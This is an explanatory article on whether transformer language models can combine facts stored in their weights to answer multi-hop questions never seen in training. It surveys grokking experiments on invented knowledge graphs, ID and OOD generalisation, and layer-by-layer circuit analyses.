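# Combining facts stored in transformer weights: multi-step reasoning over combinations never seen in training

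## Facts in weights, hops, and what counts as unseen

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed when the model answers. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and the largest Llama 3 has 405 billion. Training stores many of the facts from the training texts in the weights, so a model can complete a sentence about Stevie Wonder's mother with her name, Lula, even though the prompt doesn't contain it. Researchers call facts that a model can recall this way parametric knowledge.

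Someone who has learned that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother was Lula can name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", even if they have never seen the two facts together. Since 2022, experiments have tested whether transformers can do the same with parametric knowledge, the facts stored in their weights. Some experiments train small models from scratch on invented facts, some further train (fine-tune) existing models on new facts, and some ask large public models about real facts.

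### How a fact comes out of the weights

Take the prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which it reads from a table that is itself part of the weights. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

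new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

A vector accumulates information as it passes through the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

MLPs supply much of the stored content. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likened them to a memory of keys and values, in which one set of weights matches patterns in the incoming vector and another set supplies what the layer adds when a pattern matches. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised case. Given "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP then merges the two into one feature for the basketball player, which activates associations already stored in the weights, such as "plays basketball". In the simplest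 case, each association is a single weight.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two real models recall facts, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. In their account of the Stevie Wonder prompt, early MLPs add information associated with the name to the vector at "Wonder". Attention then carries the relation, "mother of", to the final position. In the upper layers, attention at that position extracts the association that fits the relation. To test this, they blocked the final position from reading the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. The pattern held in about 70% of the predictions, so a good part of recall happens some other way.

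*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival account of where facts are stored. In small transformers trained on invented facts, an entity's starting vector could hold all its attributes superimposed, while a small MLP selected the one that matched the relation. The frozen MLP still worked without retraining when the researchers swapped in suitable vectors for a new set of facts, which a lookup table could not do. On either account, facts are stored in fixed parameters, and the model can recall one only when the right vector reaches the right weights.

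### Two hops, and three claims in one assumption

The answer to "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", an example from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), is still Lula, but this prompt doesn't name her son. Answering it takes two atomic facts, which are single stored statements of the form (subject, relation, object): (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). Each retrieval is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. In the terms of *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), "Superstition" is the head entity, Stevie Wonder the bridge entity and Lula the tail entity. The first hop has to retrieve the bridge, because without it the model has no entity whose mother it could look up.

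A model can write down the bridge before answering, which researchers call chain of thought, or answer immediately, which they call latent or implicit reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may first write the bridge, that she was born in 1989, and then name that year's laureate, or it may immediately reply "Camilo José Cela". To reply immediately, it has to do both lookups in a single pass through its layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) found that in real models the bridge emerges in early layers and the final answer in later ones.

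The parametric-knowledge assumption is that once facts are in the weights, the model can also use them together to answer questions. It bundles three claims:

- Recall: the model can produce each fact on its own.
- Joining: the model can combine stored facts in one pass.
- Joining without precedent: it can do so even for facts that no training text ever combined.

A model can recall individual facts without being able to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy among the others. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, the model answered 97% of them correctly for people whose facts no training text had combined. On two-hop questions about the same people, such as the birthday of someone's friend, it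 scored 1%, no better than guessing.

Testing a model only on immediate answers can undercount the facts stored in its weights. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models can often recall a fact they miss when answering immediately if they first write out some reasoning, and that weaker models gain most from this.

None of the three claims is about facts supplied in the prompt. Yang and colleagues point out that models can complete the two-hop sentence if the prompt itself states that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula. Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed to combine stored facts but not facts in the prompt. One plausible reason is that attention can reach the words of the prompt at every layer, whereas a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) note in *Loop, Think,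 & Generalize* that the higher layers have no access to a fact stored only in the lower layers.

A model can fail to combine facts even when they are all in the prompt. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters all the facts it needed for 165 questions about invented families, places and numbers. The model got every sub-question right for only 36 of the questions, and it still got the main question wrong for 32 of those. This is a small sample from one fairly small model, but it means that a wrong answer about stored facts need not come from a failure to store them.

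### What "never seen in training" covers

The researchers in these experiments train the model on every atomic fact, and only the conclusion is new. If no training text states or implies who Stevie Wonder's mother was, the weights don't contain that fact. A text that calls him the son of Lula does contain it, though in an awkward form. Such facts are arbitrary in the sense of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) because no compact pattern generates them, so a model cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's. When Yu and colleagues asked models about invented entities without supplying the facts, accuracy on the single facts was 0%, so they excluded those questions from their measurements.

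Among conclusions that are new, some are much newer than others. The usual test design comes from Wang and colleagues. They generated 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each, 40,000 atomic facts in all, and split these at random into 95% and 5%. The model saw every atomic fact. It also saw two-hop conclusions, which they call inferred facts, but only ones built from the 95%. That allows two tests. An in-distribution (ID) question is an unseen combination of facts that each appeared in other combinations during training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) question draws on facts that the model saw only on their own. Kohli and colleagues add a third test, in which the chain is longer than any in training, for instance ten hops after training on at most five. In terms of the running example:

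| Kind of novelty | What the training text contained | New question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | Both facts, each also inside other combinations, such as the birthplace of the singer of "Superstition" and the mother of the singer of "Sir Duke" | Mother of the singer of "Superstition" |
| OOD | Both facts, only ever on their own; two-hop examples about other songs and singers | Mother of the singer of "Superstition" |
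| Longer chain | All the facts and many two-hop combinations of them, but no three-hop example | Birthplace of the mother of the singer of "Superstition" |

Questions in the ID and OOD rows are worded the same way and differ only in how the two facts were used in training. Nobody can tell from the question alone which kind it is, so experimenters want control over the training text.

With 20 facts per entity, the 2,000 entities yield 800,000 two-hop conclusions. About 722,000 of them use only facts from the 95%, and about 2,000 use two facts from the 5%. The other 76,000 or so use one of each, and for these it matters which hop uses the uncombined fact. In one standard setting, the training set holds 273,600 two-hop conclusions, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 atomic facts from which they derive. This inferred-to-atomic ratio, written φ, strongly affects how soon the model starts to answer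 ID questions correctly.

OOD questions test the assumption most directly. Kohli and colleagues compare the facts in these questions to facts that appear in a pretraining corpus only as plain statements and never as part of the answer to a reasoning question, as tends to happen with obscure facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) keeps the 95:5 split in a smaller world of 200 entities.

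### Why storing every conclusion is no way out

A model can't generally avoid joining facts by memorising each conclusion separately, because there are too many conclusions. Each extra hop multiplies the number of relation sequences that start from an entity by the number of relations, as Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. An entity with 20 relations has 20 atomic facts, 400 two-hop conclusions, 8,000 three-hop conclusions and 160,000 four-hop conclusions. For the 2,000 entities above, the 40,000 facts would give 16 million three-hop conclusions, each of which would have to appear in the training text.

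Ravfogel and colleagues quantify the storage needed. With R relations, a transformer that stores every k-hop answer in the entity's vector needs a vector whose length grows like Rᵏ. A transformer that looks up one fact per layer only needs to store the single facts, whatever the number of hops, but it needs a layer for each hop.

Stored conclusions also become outdated when the facts behind them change. In the 2,000-entity world, each atomic fact takes part in an average of 40 two-hop conclusions and 1,200 three-hop ones. If someone corrects a single fact in the weights, a model that derives its conclusions will follow the correction, while a model that has memorised them will keep giving the old answers until someone corrects those too. Yang and colleagues apply this to model editing, the practice of changing individual facts in a trained model. They argue that editing base facts will never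 be enough if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them.

A large model can memorise just the popular conclusions. Its training data probably includes sentences that link "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder's family, so a right answer about famous people is weak evidence that the model combined separate facts.

### From knowledge bases to the compositionality gap

The question grew out of earlier work on recall alone. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as subject, relation and object. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly, here with "Florence". Without fine-tuning, BERT-large, a leading model of the time, had the right answer among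 its ten best guesses for 57.1% of open-domain questions, compared with 63.5% for a system built for the purpose.

He, Wang and Wang (2024) later pushed recall much further in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, training models on 46 million facts from the public database Wikidata. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored 81.64% on F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers. The models were less reliable at inferring facts missing from the database, and He and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning had to improve before they could serve as full knowledge bases.

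Ofir Press and colleagues had already named this weakness the compositionality gap in 2022. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, along with the two single-hop questions behind each one. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly. If a model answers both parts of 60 questions correctly but gets the combined version right for only 24, its gap is 36 out of 60, or 60%. Larger models recalled more facts, but the gap did not shrink as the models grew, up to 175 billion parameters, which suggested that scale did not make them better at combining the facts they recalled.

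The claim that the gap "does not shrink with size" is too strong as a general statement. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) used a wider set of tasks, including arithmetic and translation, and found that the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement from 70 billion parameters to 405 billion. The prompts and tasks differ from those used in 2022, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

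The gap can overstate or understate how often a model fails to combine facts. One correct answer to a sub-question may be luck, as Yu and colleagues object, and the gap then counts an unreliable memory as a failure to combine facts. They required models to answer each fact consistently across several paraphrases, which removed 15% to 44% of the cases that the ordinary check would have accepted. The measured failure rate fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so most of the failure remained. A correct combined answer may also come from a shortcut, such as a conclusion stated in the model's training data. Both errors are hard to rule out for a public model with an undisclosed corpus, so Wang and colleagues used invented entities, which let them list every sentence the model was trained on.

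## Two-step questions on an invented knowledge graph

Much of the later work starts from *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (NeurIPS 2024), in which Wang and colleagues trained a standard transformer on their world of 2,000 invented entities. The model learned to combine facts stored in its weights, but only after very long training, and only if it had already seen each fact in some other combination. When other groups trained a standard model in the same way, it also failed to combine facts it had seen only on their own. Researchers have since refined the explanation for this failure and found ways around it.

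### The graph and the model

A knowledge graph is a network in which every entity is a point and every fact is a labelled arrow from one entity to another. Wang and colleagues generated theirs at random, drawing 20 of 200 possible relations for each entity and pointing each one at a random entity. Real facts have regularities that help a model guess well, such as a singer probably sharing his mother's nationality. A random graph has none, so a blind guess is right about once in 2,000 tries, and a model can only work out an unseen conclusion by going through the bridge entity.

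Each entity and each relation is a single token. In the running example, the question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" shrinks to three tokens (Superstition, singer, mother), and the next token should be Lula. A question about a single fact has two tokens, such as Stevie Wonder, mother. With h for the head entity, b for the bridge and t for the tail, the rule to learn is:

if (h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) are facts, then (h, r₁, r₂) → t

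Wang and colleagues never stated this rule to the model, which saw only examples that follow it.

The model is a GPT-2 with 8 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads (attention units that work in parallel) in each layer. It has about 57 million weights, less than half as many as the smallest standard GPT-2. The researchers started from random weights, so the model had no earlier knowledge that could help or interfere. At each training step, the model read 512 examples, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make the right final entity more probable. The algorithm also shrank all the weights slightly at each step, a common practice called weight decay that helps explain the results.

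At φ = 7.2, the atomic facts and combined examples total 313,600 training examples, and one pass through them takes about 613 steps. Each OOD fact appears only once per pass, on its own. Each ID fact also appears once on its own, and on average about seven times as the first hop of a combined example and seven times as the second hop.

### Grokking on ID questions, zero on OOD questions

After about 14,000 steps, or 23 passes, the model answered over 99% of the training examples correctly. Until then, its accuracy on ID questions, which are new combinations of facts it knew, had never exceeded 9.2%, which is far better than guessing but still low.

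As Wang and colleagues kept training, ID accuracy kept rising and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps (roughly 700,000 steps, or 1,100 passes over the same examples). Researchers call it grokking when a model generalises only after training long past the point where it fits its training set. They first saw it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks, and Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to observe it for reasoning over stored knowledge.

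OOD accuracy stayed at zero even when the researchers extended training to 2 million steps. By then each OOD fact had appeared in training more than 3,000 times. The model could recall nearly all of these facts, and it had long been able to answer the same kind of question about ID facts. Of the three claims in the parametric-knowledge assumption, two held: the model could recall facts, and it could join them after enough training. The third failed, because the model could not join facts that had never been used in a two-step question during training.

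Kohli and colleagues got the same result in 2026 with a standard 8-layer model on a graph of the same size. They tested it on nearly 2,000 OOD questions, and its accuracy stayed at zero however long they trained it.

### What changes the speed, and what does not

Wang and colleagues then varied φ from 3.6 to 18 while keeping the number of entities at 2,000. ID accuracy rose sooner when there were more combined examples per atomic fact. At φ = 18 the delay disappeared, and the model reached 96.7% on ID questions before it had finished fitting the training set. OOD accuracy was zero at every value of φ.

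φ has a ceiling in this graph. A bridge entity has about 19 ID facts on average, so each ID fact can be the first hop of about 19 ID combinations, and φ cannot go above 19. At φ = 18 the training set therefore contains about 95% of all possible ID combinations, compared with 38% at φ = 7.2. Raising φ gives the model more examples per fact and also leaves fewer combinations for it to work out. Because every entity had 20 facts in all these runs, they cannot show which of the two speeds up generalisation.

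Raising φ also makes the training set larger, and earlier explanations of grokking held that models switch from memorising to generalising once the data pass a critical size. To separate size from φ, the researchers fixed φ at 9 and compared graphs of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities. The largest has 1.71 million combined examples, against 342,000 in the smallest. The gap between fitting the training set and answering ID questions, measured in passes over the training set, stayed about the same, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero. They concluded that grokking depends on the make-up of the training data, not its size. However, one pass over the largest graph takes five times as many steps as one over the smallest, so more data still takes more computation.

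A single ratio for the whole training set may be too coarse for real data, because some relations appear in combinations far more often than others. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) defines the ratio separately for each relation and argues that a knowledge base can support some multi-hop reasoning even if only some of its relations reach the necessary ratio.

Wang and colleagues also tried wider models with 24 and 36 layers, the largest with more than ten times as many weights as the standard model. These learned in fewer steps but still scored zero on OOD questions. However, the published curves for this comparison stop at around 30,000 steps or earlier, while the 8-layer model trained for 2 million. The evidence that larger models don't help is therefore much weaker than the evidence that longer training doesn't.

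### Two ways to look inside

To find out how the model reached its answers, the researchers trained it at φ = 9 and used two standard methods to examine 300 of its combined training examples at successive stages of training.

With the first method, the logit lens, the researchers applied the model's last step, which turns a vector into a score for each token, to the vectors after earlier layers and checked which token scored highest. If "Stevie Wonder" scores highest for the vector at "singer" after layer 5, the bridge is present there.

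A model may carry information that it does not use, so the researchers also used causal tracing, which tests whether the answer depends on a particular vector. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a question (h, r₁, r₂) and record all the intermediate vectors.
2. Run it again with one token swapped for a random token of the same type, chosen so that the answer changes. For example, replace "singer" with another relation. Record the vectors again.
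3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the second run. Then let the remaining layers finish.

If the answer changes in the third run, it depended on the vector that the researchers overwrote. They define causal strength as the fraction of examples in which the answer changes.

### A lower zone for the first fact, an upper zone for the second

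In the fully trained model, these tests revealed a circuit, a path of computation through the layers, that divides at layer 5. The lower layers use the head entity and the first relation to retrieve the first fact, so by layer 5 the vector at the first relation's position holds the bridge entity. The vector at the second relation's position still holds only the second relation, and changing either of the earlier tokens doesn't affect it. The upper layers use the bridge entity and the second relation to retrieve the second fact and produce the tail entity at the last position.

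Wang and colleagues found this circuit by elimination. They started with nine vectors, taking one for each of the three tokens at three points in the network, which were the input, after layer 5 and after layer 8. They removed two of the three vectors after layer 8 because no later layer could carry their content to the last position, where the answer appears. They also removed the layer-5 vector at the head entity because overwriting it made little difference to the answer. That left six vectors and the links between them that survived the same kind of test.

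They also looked at how the circuit formed. When the model had just fitted its training set, before grokking began, the bridge was already readable at layer 5, but overwriting the vector that held it hardly changed the answer. Overwriting it had a much larger effect as ID accuracy rose, and over the same period the second relation became readable in the layer-5 vector at its own position. The researchers infer that the model at first memorised the combined examples, linking each three-token question directly to its answer, and only later built the second retrieval in the upper layers.

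*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) supports the decision not to rely on the logit lens alone. In the paper's 8-layer model, the lens already recovered the bridge from 92% of the vectors for ID first hops while the model was still memorising and could not yet answer questions that combined facts in new ways.

A delayed rise in accuracy does not prove that a model has built this circuit either. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of graph to train a transformer whose layers share weights. They added training questions that used OOD facts only as the second hop. Accuracy on OOD questions rose late, as in grokking, but they found no correct bridge in the middle layers with the logit lens. This is limited evidence for a different mechanism, since the model might use a bridge in a form that the logit lens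 cannot read, but it is a reason to look for the circuit itself.

### Why memorised answers give way to the circuit

Training replaces a solution that already fits the training set almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of items each solution has to store.

A model that memorises stores every atomic fact and every combined example. With 40,000 atomic facts, of which 38,000 are ID facts, that makes

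40,000 + 38,000 × φ

items. A model that uses the two-zone circuit stores the atomic facts in its lower layers, and in its upper layers a second copy of those that occur as second hops in training. Only ID facts can occur there, so the total is at most 40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000. Wang and colleagues use the rounder limit of twice the number of atomic facts, or 80,000. At φ = 7.2 memorising takes 313,600 items, four times as many as the circuit needs.

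| φ | Combined examples in training | Share of all ID combinations | Items to memorise | Ratio to the circuit's 78,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 19% | 176,800 | 2.3 |
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 245,200 | 3.1 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 313,600 | 4.0 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 382,000 | 4.9 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 518,800 | 6.7 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 724,000 | 9.3 |

The model has enough room to memorise every training answer. Picking one entity out of 2,000 takes about 11 bits, so memorising all 313,600 items takes about 3.4 million bits. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured a capacity of about 1.6 bits per weight for single facts. At that rate, the model's 57 million weights could store the whole training set more than 25 times.

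Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the training algorithm tends to settle on simpler solutions, partly because of weight decay. The model memorises answers first, and once these fit the training set there is little error left to reduce. But weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so training must continually rebuild those that store thousands of separate answers. A solution that gives the same answers with fewer stored items can work with less weight, so training gradually shifts towards it.

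The account fits the effect of φ, since a higher φ means memorising requires storing more facts, while the number the circuit must store has a fixed limit. It also fits the finding that graph size has no effect. If the number of entities doubles at the same φ, both totals double and their ratio, (1 + 0.95φ) / 1.95, stays the same. Wang and colleagues also varied weight decay between 0.03 and 0.3 and found that stronger decay made grokking happen earlier, as the account predicts. This is weaker evidence for the account, because other explanations of grokking also give weight decay a role.

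By the formula, memorising needs fewer items than the circuit when φ is below 1. Wang and colleagues report nothing lower than φ = 3.6, so their runs don't test this. The nearest evidence is in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which used a smaller world and trained on two combined examples for each atomic fact that took part in combinations. By the same count, memorising needs only a third more items than the circuit there, and the standard 8-layer model never reached 32% on ID questions in 3,000 passes. This fits the account, although the model was much smaller and the training data were different.

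Counting stored facts is only a rough measure of a solution's complexity. It leaves out the mechanism that moves the bridge from one position to another, on the grounds that this mechanism hardly grows as facts are added. The claim that each fact needs two copies is also partly an inference from the circuit. Johnston and colleagues found that the amount of information their models could hold is consistent with storing each fact twice, but they could not read the intermediate answers directly from the models.

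### Why uncombined facts fail

The circuit that answers ID questions also explains why accuracy on OOD questions is zero. Training puts a fact into the upper layers only if it is the second hop of some training example. A typical ID fact is the second hop about seven times in every pass through the training data, while an OOD fact never is. Copying an OOD fact into the upper layers would therefore not improve any training answer, and weight decay would gradually remove any copy that arose by chance.

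Suppose the model has learned (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula) only as separate facts, and is then asked who the mother of Superstition's singer is. The lower layers retrieve Stevie Wonder, and the vector at the last position holds "mother". The upper layers receive both but have no entry for (Stevie Wonder, mother), because that fact is stored in the lower layers.

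Wang and colleagues found that the first part works on OOD questions, where the two layer-5 vectors hold the bridge and the second relation just as they do on ID questions. Kohli and colleagues likewise found that their standard model recovered the bridge on OOD questions and then failed at the second hop. These results are direct evidence that retrieval fails at the second fact. The claim that this fact is missing from the upper layers is a well-supported inference.

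If the explanation is right, several changes should remove the failure, and researchers have tried some of them. When Wang and colleagues shared weights between the lower four and upper four layers, so that one stored copy of the facts served both hops, the model began to answer OOD questions, though much later than ID ones. On a task that compares two entities, such as which is younger, the standard transformer handled OOD facts without weight sharing, because it can look up both values in parallel in the lower layers. When Venuto and Venuto showed the standard model all its facts a second time, in the position of a second hop, OOD accuracy rose to 100% on a small graph.

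That last result weakens one of Wang and colleagues' conclusions. They traced the problem to the transformer's non-recurrent design, which stops layers from sharing what they store. The design does make a second copy of the facts necessary, but a standard transformer can acquire that copy from different training text. Their score of zero therefore applies to standard transformers trained on text in which the facts never appear as second hops, not to standard transformers in general.

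The explanation also predicts that an OOD fact should work as the first hop when the second hop is an ID fact, since the lower layers hold both kinds of fact. Wang and colleagues' OOD questions cannot test this because each uses two OOD facts. Ye and colleagues tested it and found that OOD facts eventually worked as first hops but never as second hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that success depends on whether the second hop is ID or OOD.

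Storing the facts in the right layers may not be enough for a model to answer two-hop questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned on invented facts, with only selected layers updated so that it would store the first fact in earlier layers than the second. The model still failed to answer two-hop questions without written steps. This doesn't refute the account for Wang and colleagues' model, which was trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned. It suggests that the upper layers must also be able to use the bridge in the form the lower layers produce, which the number of stored facts doesn't measure.

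### How far the setup is from a language model

Wang and colleagues used quite artificial data so that they could control what was in the training set. They relaxed one simplification by giving each entity a two-token name, with up to 40 entities sharing a first or last token, because real names often take several tokens and share parts with other names. Sharing tokens delayed generalisation on ID questions but never prevented it, and OOD accuracy was again zero. They did not rerun the experiments extensively with different random starting points, and say only that preliminary checks showed very stable results. Other groups have replicated the OOD failure, which largely makes up for the missing reruns, but there is much less evidence for the exact timings, such as the factor of 50.

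Language models usually train on most of their text far fewer times than this model did, although popular facts recur in many different texts. At φ = 7.2, this model needed about 1,100 passes over its training text to master ID questions. At φ = 18, where there was no delay, fitting the training set could still take up to 25,000 steps, or about 18 passes.

Zhang and Chen point to a more basic difference, which is that Wang and colleagues trained their model to predict only the final entity in each example, whereas language models are trained to predict every token. At the first relation's position, where the circuit stores the bridge, a language model would also have to predict the next token, which in a two-hop sentence is not the bridge. To see whether this matters, Zhang and Chen trained models both ways on two separate invented graphs of 500 entities each. The training data included atomic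 facts from both graphs but combined examples from only one.

The standard 8-layer model answered at most 1.2% of OOD questions correctly under either kind of training, so the OOD failure also occurs when the model is trained on every token. This result provides little evidence about grokking, because the model did poorly on ID questions too. Neither experiment shows whether a standard transformer trained to predict every token would still build the two-zone circuit at a φ as high as Wang and colleagues used.

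## Why the second fact is the one that fails

Ye and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that an OOD fact can eventually serve as the first hop of a question but never as the second. They also examined when the first hop starts to work and which training examples the second hop needs.

### Four kinds of question

Ye and colleagues trained the same 8-layer model as Wang and colleagues on the same kind of graph, again with φ at 7.2, and tested it on 3,000 questions for each way of filling the two hops with ID and OOD facts. Suppose the training text states who sang "Superstition" but never combines that fact with another, while it does combine the fact about Stevie Wonder's mother with facts about other songs. The question "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" is then OOD–ID, because its first fact was never combined in training. If the training text instead combines the fact about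 the singer with other facts but only ever states who his mother is, the question is ID–OOD.

The model learned in three stages:

- Memorisation: it fitted the atomic facts and the combined training examples, and answered almost no new questions.
- ID generalisation: after the usual grokking delay, it began to answer new ID–ID questions.
- Cross-distribution generalisation: much later, it began to answer OOD–ID questions too.

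Ye and colleagues extended training to as long as three weeks to make the third stage stable. They show their accuracies as curves, but *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) repeated the experiment for 3.5 million steps and gives approximate final figures:

| First hop | Second hop | Stage in which accuracy rises | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID | ID | Second | 100% |
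| OOD | ID | Third | Over 80% |
| ID | OOD | Never | Almost zero |
| OOD | OOD | Never | Almost zero |

The pattern also appears in a larger model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data, and it reached the third stage too, although its accuracy on OOD–ID questions fluctuated widely.

### Withholding a fact from the second position

Unlike ID facts, OOD facts are missing from both the first and second hops of the training examples. To isolate the effect of the second hop, Ye and colleagues picked some ID facts and removed every training example that used them as the second hop, but kept examples that used them as the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed these facts as second hops, while its performance on all other questions was unaffected. The result was the same whether or not the training text also stated the facts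 on their own.

So it isn't enough for a fact to have appeared in some combination. A model can learn to use (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula) as the first hop, when asked for the birthplace of Stevie Wonder's mother, and still be unable to use it as the second hop, when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The usual definition of an ID question doesn't mention position, but it works in these experiments because a typical ID fact is also the second hop of several training examples.

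At a checkpoint early in the second stage, the model was also more accurate on questions whose second fact had appeared more often as a second hop in training. This is weaker evidence than the removal experiment, because a fact that is often a second hop tends to belong to an entity that is often a bridge, and either could have raised accuracy.

### Learning facts from combinations alone

Even if stating a fact doesn't prepare it for the second hop, it can speed up learning. Ye and colleagues trained a model only on two-hop examples, without stating the atomic facts, and it still learned to answer new ID–ID questions. Adding the ID facts as statements made this happen much earlier.

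The two-hop example ("Superstition", singer, mother) → Lula never mentions Stevie Wonder, but the model can plausibly infer the bridge entity from the answers. ("Superstition", singer) and ("Sir Duke", singer) lead to the same answer whichever relation comes next, so the model can use one unnamed vector as the bridge entity for both and attach the mother, the birthplace and so on to it.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. In the first, Ye and colleagues removed some ID facts as statements but kept the two-hop examples that depended on them. The model could still complete the missing statements, such as by naming the singer of "Superstition", as long as other statements with the same answer remained. It gained this ability at the same time as it began to answer new ID–ID questions. In the second, they removed all the ID statements and kept only the OOD ones. The model at first completed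 some of the missing statements correctly, but lost this ability as its two-hop accuracy rose. A vector can therefore serve as a bridge even if the model can't turn it into the entity's name.

These models therefore learn the knowledge they use in the second hop from the two-hop examples. This is evidence against the parametric-knowledge assumption that a model stores facts from plain statements and then combines them.

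The statements speed up learning because each position in a transformer takes in information only from earlier positions. The vector at "singer" in "Superstition, singer" is therefore the same whether the text stops there or continues with "mother". Training on the statement changes the same vector that the two-hop question uses, pushing it towards a form from which the model can name Stevie Wonder. This leaves fewer possibilities to search.

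### How an uncombined fact comes to work as a first hop

Only the first hop benefits from a shared vector. When the model learns (Stevie Wonder, mother) as a statement, "mother" follows the token for Stevie Wonder. In the two-hop question, "mother" follows "Superstition, singer", so the vectors at "mother" in the two cases need not have anything in common.

The shared vector isn't enough by itself, or the model would answer OOD–ID questions as soon as it could answer ID–ID questions. During the second stage, the model still failed on OOD–ID questions even though the logit lens could already read the correct bridge from 81% of the vectors that came from OOD facts. The figure was 99% when Ye and colleagues let the rest of the model process those vectors first.

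They therefore looked at how closely the vectors for one bridge entity resemble each other. For each entity, they collected the vectors after layer 5 at the first relation's position, from all the first hops that lead to it. They compared these by cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ye and colleagues averaged each entity's vectors from ID facts to get a centre. They then measured ID cohesion, the average similarity between the ID vectors and their centre, and OOD alignment, the average similarity between the OOD vectors and that same centre. Cohesion rose together with accuracy on ID–ID questions, and alignment rose later, together with accuracy on OOD–ID questions.

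*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested the same idea by intervening on the model. The researchers took a two-hop question that the model had trained on and replaced its bridge vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from a different single fact. In the running example, this would mean replacing the vector from "Superstition, singer" with the one from "Sir Duke, singer". If the model represents Stevie Wonder consistently, the answer shouldn't change. Replacements from ID facts began to preserve the answer as ID–ID accuracy rose, and replacements from OOD facts did so as OOD–ID accuracy rose. Replacing the vector with random noise destroyed the answers, which confirms that the model relies on it.

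Consistency appears to be necessary but not sufficient. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues found that cohesion levelled off early while ID–ID accuracy was still rising, presumably because the model also had to learn how to use the vectors.

OOD facts join the existing clusters only when they make up a small enough share of the facts. When Ye and colleagues made 20% of the facts OOD, the model reached the third stage, but at 50% and 70% neither alignment nor OOD–ID accuracy rose. When they removed the ID statements and kept the OOD ones, OOD–ID accuracy stayed near chance. They conclude that the success on OOD–ID questions is "illusory", a side effect of the structure that ID facts provide. That seems too harsh, since the model does retrieve the right bridge from a fact it has only seen stated, and uses it. But it does so only when most of the other facts have appeared in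 combinations. Ye and colleagues argue that real training text resembles their 95:5 split, because most knowledge appears in richly connected contexts, but they don't measure this.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

The replacement experiments explain why the first hop starts working, but they can't explain why the second fails, because the lower layers build the bridge correctly in ID–OOD questions too. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* locates the second-hop failure in the upper layers and traces it to what those layers learn from atomic facts.

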